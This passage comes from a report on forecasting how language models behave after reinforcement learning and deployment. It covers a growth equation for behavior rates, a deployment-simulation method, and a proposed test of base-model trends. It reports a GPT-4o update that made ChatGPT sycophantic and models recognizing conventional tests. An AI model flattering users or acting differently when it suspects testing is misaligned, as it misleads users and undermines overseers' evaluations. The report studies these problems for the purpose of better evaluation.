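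Binz and colleagues checked whether confidence alone explains the gap. If it did, the tuned models would pick the human response at least as often as the base models, but they picked it less often. Confidence could still account for part of the gap, and fitting a temperature to each model before scoring it is one way to find out. In the example, a temperature of about 5.4 would turn the 99% into 70% and make the two models equal.

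The result also held in the other prompt formats the researchers tried. One reason for the base models' advantage is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, while most post-training rewards correct or helpful answers. This advantage is fair if the aim is to simulate people. Post-training helps when it has the same aim. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on some of the Psych-201 experiments, predicted human behavior better on experiments it had not seen (d = 0.28).

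### Forecasting behavior through reinforcement learning

Reflection presents a method for forecasting how common a behavior will be after reinforcement learning. The method starts from the model after supervised fine-tuning and uses an equation from population genetics, in which a trait spreads if it gives its carriers an advantage.

Beam's training used GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and pushes the model toward those that score above the group's average. Let π be the share of responses that show some behavior, and let g be how much higher they score than the other responses, in standard deviations. Responses with the behavior then beat the average by g(1 − π), and the others fall short of it by gπ. The push on each kind is proportional to its share times its advantage, so one kind gains as much weight as the other loses. The log-odds of the behavior, L, therefore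 change at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

where t counts batches of training and κη is a constant for how fast the model learns. The researchers estimate κη from one completed run and reuse it. They measure π and g before training starts, from a few dozen groups of responses.

For example, let κη be 0.1 and g be 0.5, and suppose that 20% of responses show the behavior at the start. The log-odds rise by 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016 in the first batch, which moves the share from 20% to 20.3%. The table shows the result after 100 batches:

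| Share before reinforcement learning | If the reward favors it (g = 0.5) | If the reward disfavors it (g = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 69% | 8% |

Reinforcement learning hardly changes a rare behavior, because few responses contain it for training to act on. If the top row were a small model and the bottom row a large one, a slope of 18 points before reinforcement learning would become about 67 points under one reward and 6 under the other. Forecasting the slope after training therefore requires knowing the reward as well as the starting rates.

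Reflection tested a related equation on 318 training runs, using it to predict how much each part of the reward would increase. Predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on pass@k. The company reports more modest success with unwanted behaviors, where the method predicted whether different rewards would make them more or less common. Reflection used these predictions to reduce unnecessary formatting and responses that relied too much on templates. All the runs come from one company's work on one model, so the method's accuracy elsewhere is unknown.

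The method does not start from the base model, and supervised fine-tuning can greatly change the starting rates. Beam rarely declined to answer factual questions at first, so the company added fine-tuning examples of such questions and had the model decline in two-thirds of them. A forecast based on how often Beam declined before these examples were added would have been close to zero.

Even the score after fine-tuning can be misleading. Making the reasoning in the conversational examples more concise did not change the model's initial score for conversation quality, but the score then improved much faster under the same reinforcement learning. Training on one kind of task can also affect behavior on others. Beam learned to ask follow-up questions in tasks that required them, then began asking unnecessary ones in ordinary conversation.

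A few dozen groups are also too few to detect rare behaviors. If they contain 480 responses in total, a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 responses has a 62% chance of not appearing.

### From the model to the product

A forecast of the assistant's behavior still leaves out the system prompt, tools, filters and users that make up the deployed system. Changing the software that connects a model to a task can affect the model's score more than switching to a newer version of the model.

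ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to play unfamiliar games. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. An adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 100% for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the adapted setup. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) gives the successor's score on the standard setup as 70.3%.

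| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gain | 7.6 points | 0.1 points |

The gain between versions nearly disappears on the adapted setup because the older model already scored close to the maximum there. The standard setup tests models from different developers under the same conditions, while the adapted one may be closer to how people use this model, so neither score is the only correct one.

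A model's dispositions also depend on the rest of the system. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

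OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI failed to test for it rather than forecasting it wrongly. Three days after the rollout began, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

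A scaling curve for base models would have been little help. OpenAI describes these updates as new post-training. If both versions came from the same base model, any forecast based on that model would have been the same for both.

### Evidence from real traffic

A more direct approach is to test a new model on conversations that people have already had. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* does this in four steps:

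1. Take recent conversations with an older model and remove its last reply.
2. Have the new model write a reply instead.
3. Count how often the new replies show each kind of unwanted behavior.
4. After release, measure the same rates in real traffic and compare.

Simulating deployment predicts the direction of large changes well. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* examined GPT-5.4 behaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 92% of cases, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. Forecasts based on deliberately challenging prompts were right in 54% of cases, which is close to chance.

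One reason may be that models can often recognize conventional tests. The simulated conversations were much closer to real use on measures of whether a model suspects it is being tested. Challenging prompts also concentrate on situations that few users create, so a model can improve on them while its everyday behavior gets worse.

Users may respond differently to the new model or bring it new kinds of tasks, and the simulation misses these changes because it relies on old conversations. Agents are harder to simulate because the simulation must also generate realistic results from the tools they use. It can count only behaviors that someone has thought to look for or notices in the replies. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably appear only after release, when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

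Outsiders can use a version of the method, since the same study found that simulations built from public chat data were still informative about rates in OpenAI's own traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines this approach as a way for governments and independent researchers to test models realistically.

However, the simulation requires the finished assistant. It can be used to predict behavior in deployment from behavior in testing, but not to predict an assistant's behavior from its base model's or a large model's behavior from a small one's.

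### A test of whether base trends predict deployed behavior

To close those two gaps, researchers would have to make a forecast that could turn out to be wrong. One possible design is:

1. Train and post-train several small models with one recipe, and measure the same behaviors in each base model and assistant.
2. Choose the larger size to predict. Fix its post-training, system prompt, tools, scoring rules and sample of users.
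3. Publish one forecast based on the trend in the smaller base models and another based only on the smaller assistants.
4. Post-train the larger model, release it, and count the behaviors in a random sample of real conversations, with graders who do not know which model wrote each reply.
5. Compare the errors of the two forecasts.

A forecast from the base models' trend has to be more accurate than a simpler forecast that extends the assistants' own trend. Suppose that an unwanted behavior appears in 10, 14, 18 and 22 of every 100,000 replies from base models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and in 6, 7, 8 and 9 of every 100,000 from the assistants post-trained from them. Extending the assistants' trend gives 10 for an assistant with 16 billion parameters. Extending the base trend gives 26, and subtracting 8.5, the average reduction from post-training, gives 17.5. If the actual rate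 is 11, the assistants' forecast is off by 1 and the base forecast by 6.5.

One could improve the base forecast by also extending the trend in the reduction, which grows with size from 4 to 13. The reduction at 16 billion parameters would then be 16 and the forecast would be 10, the same as the forecast from the assistants alone, so the base models would have added nothing.

Base measurements could still help if they provided information that the smaller assistants do not. For instance, the larger base model might show the behavior in 40 of every 100,000 replies instead of the expected 26. A third forecast could include that measurement, which is available before post-training starts.

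Testing forecasts of rare behaviors requires a lot of data. In 200,000 replies, the two original forecasts predict 20 and 35 cases. Chance would typically move the count by about 5, so 200,000 replies would usually be enough to tell the forecasts apart, but 20,000 would not. The researchers should also randomly assign users to the new assistant or a smaller one. Otherwise, the larger model might attract people with harder tasks, and a difference between users would look like an effect of model size.

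One success would not prove much, because either forecast could be more accurate by luck. A convincing test would cover several model families and many behaviors, including some that the developer tried to change and some that it left alone.

Keeping the post-training fixed may be the hardest condition for a developer to accept. If an early dangerous trend appeared in the base models, the developer would want to change the training to prevent it, and that change would make the original forecast fail. The developer could instead post-train one copy of the larger model with the original recipe and another with an improved recipe. It could then release only the improved copy and test the forecast on the other by replaying real conversations.
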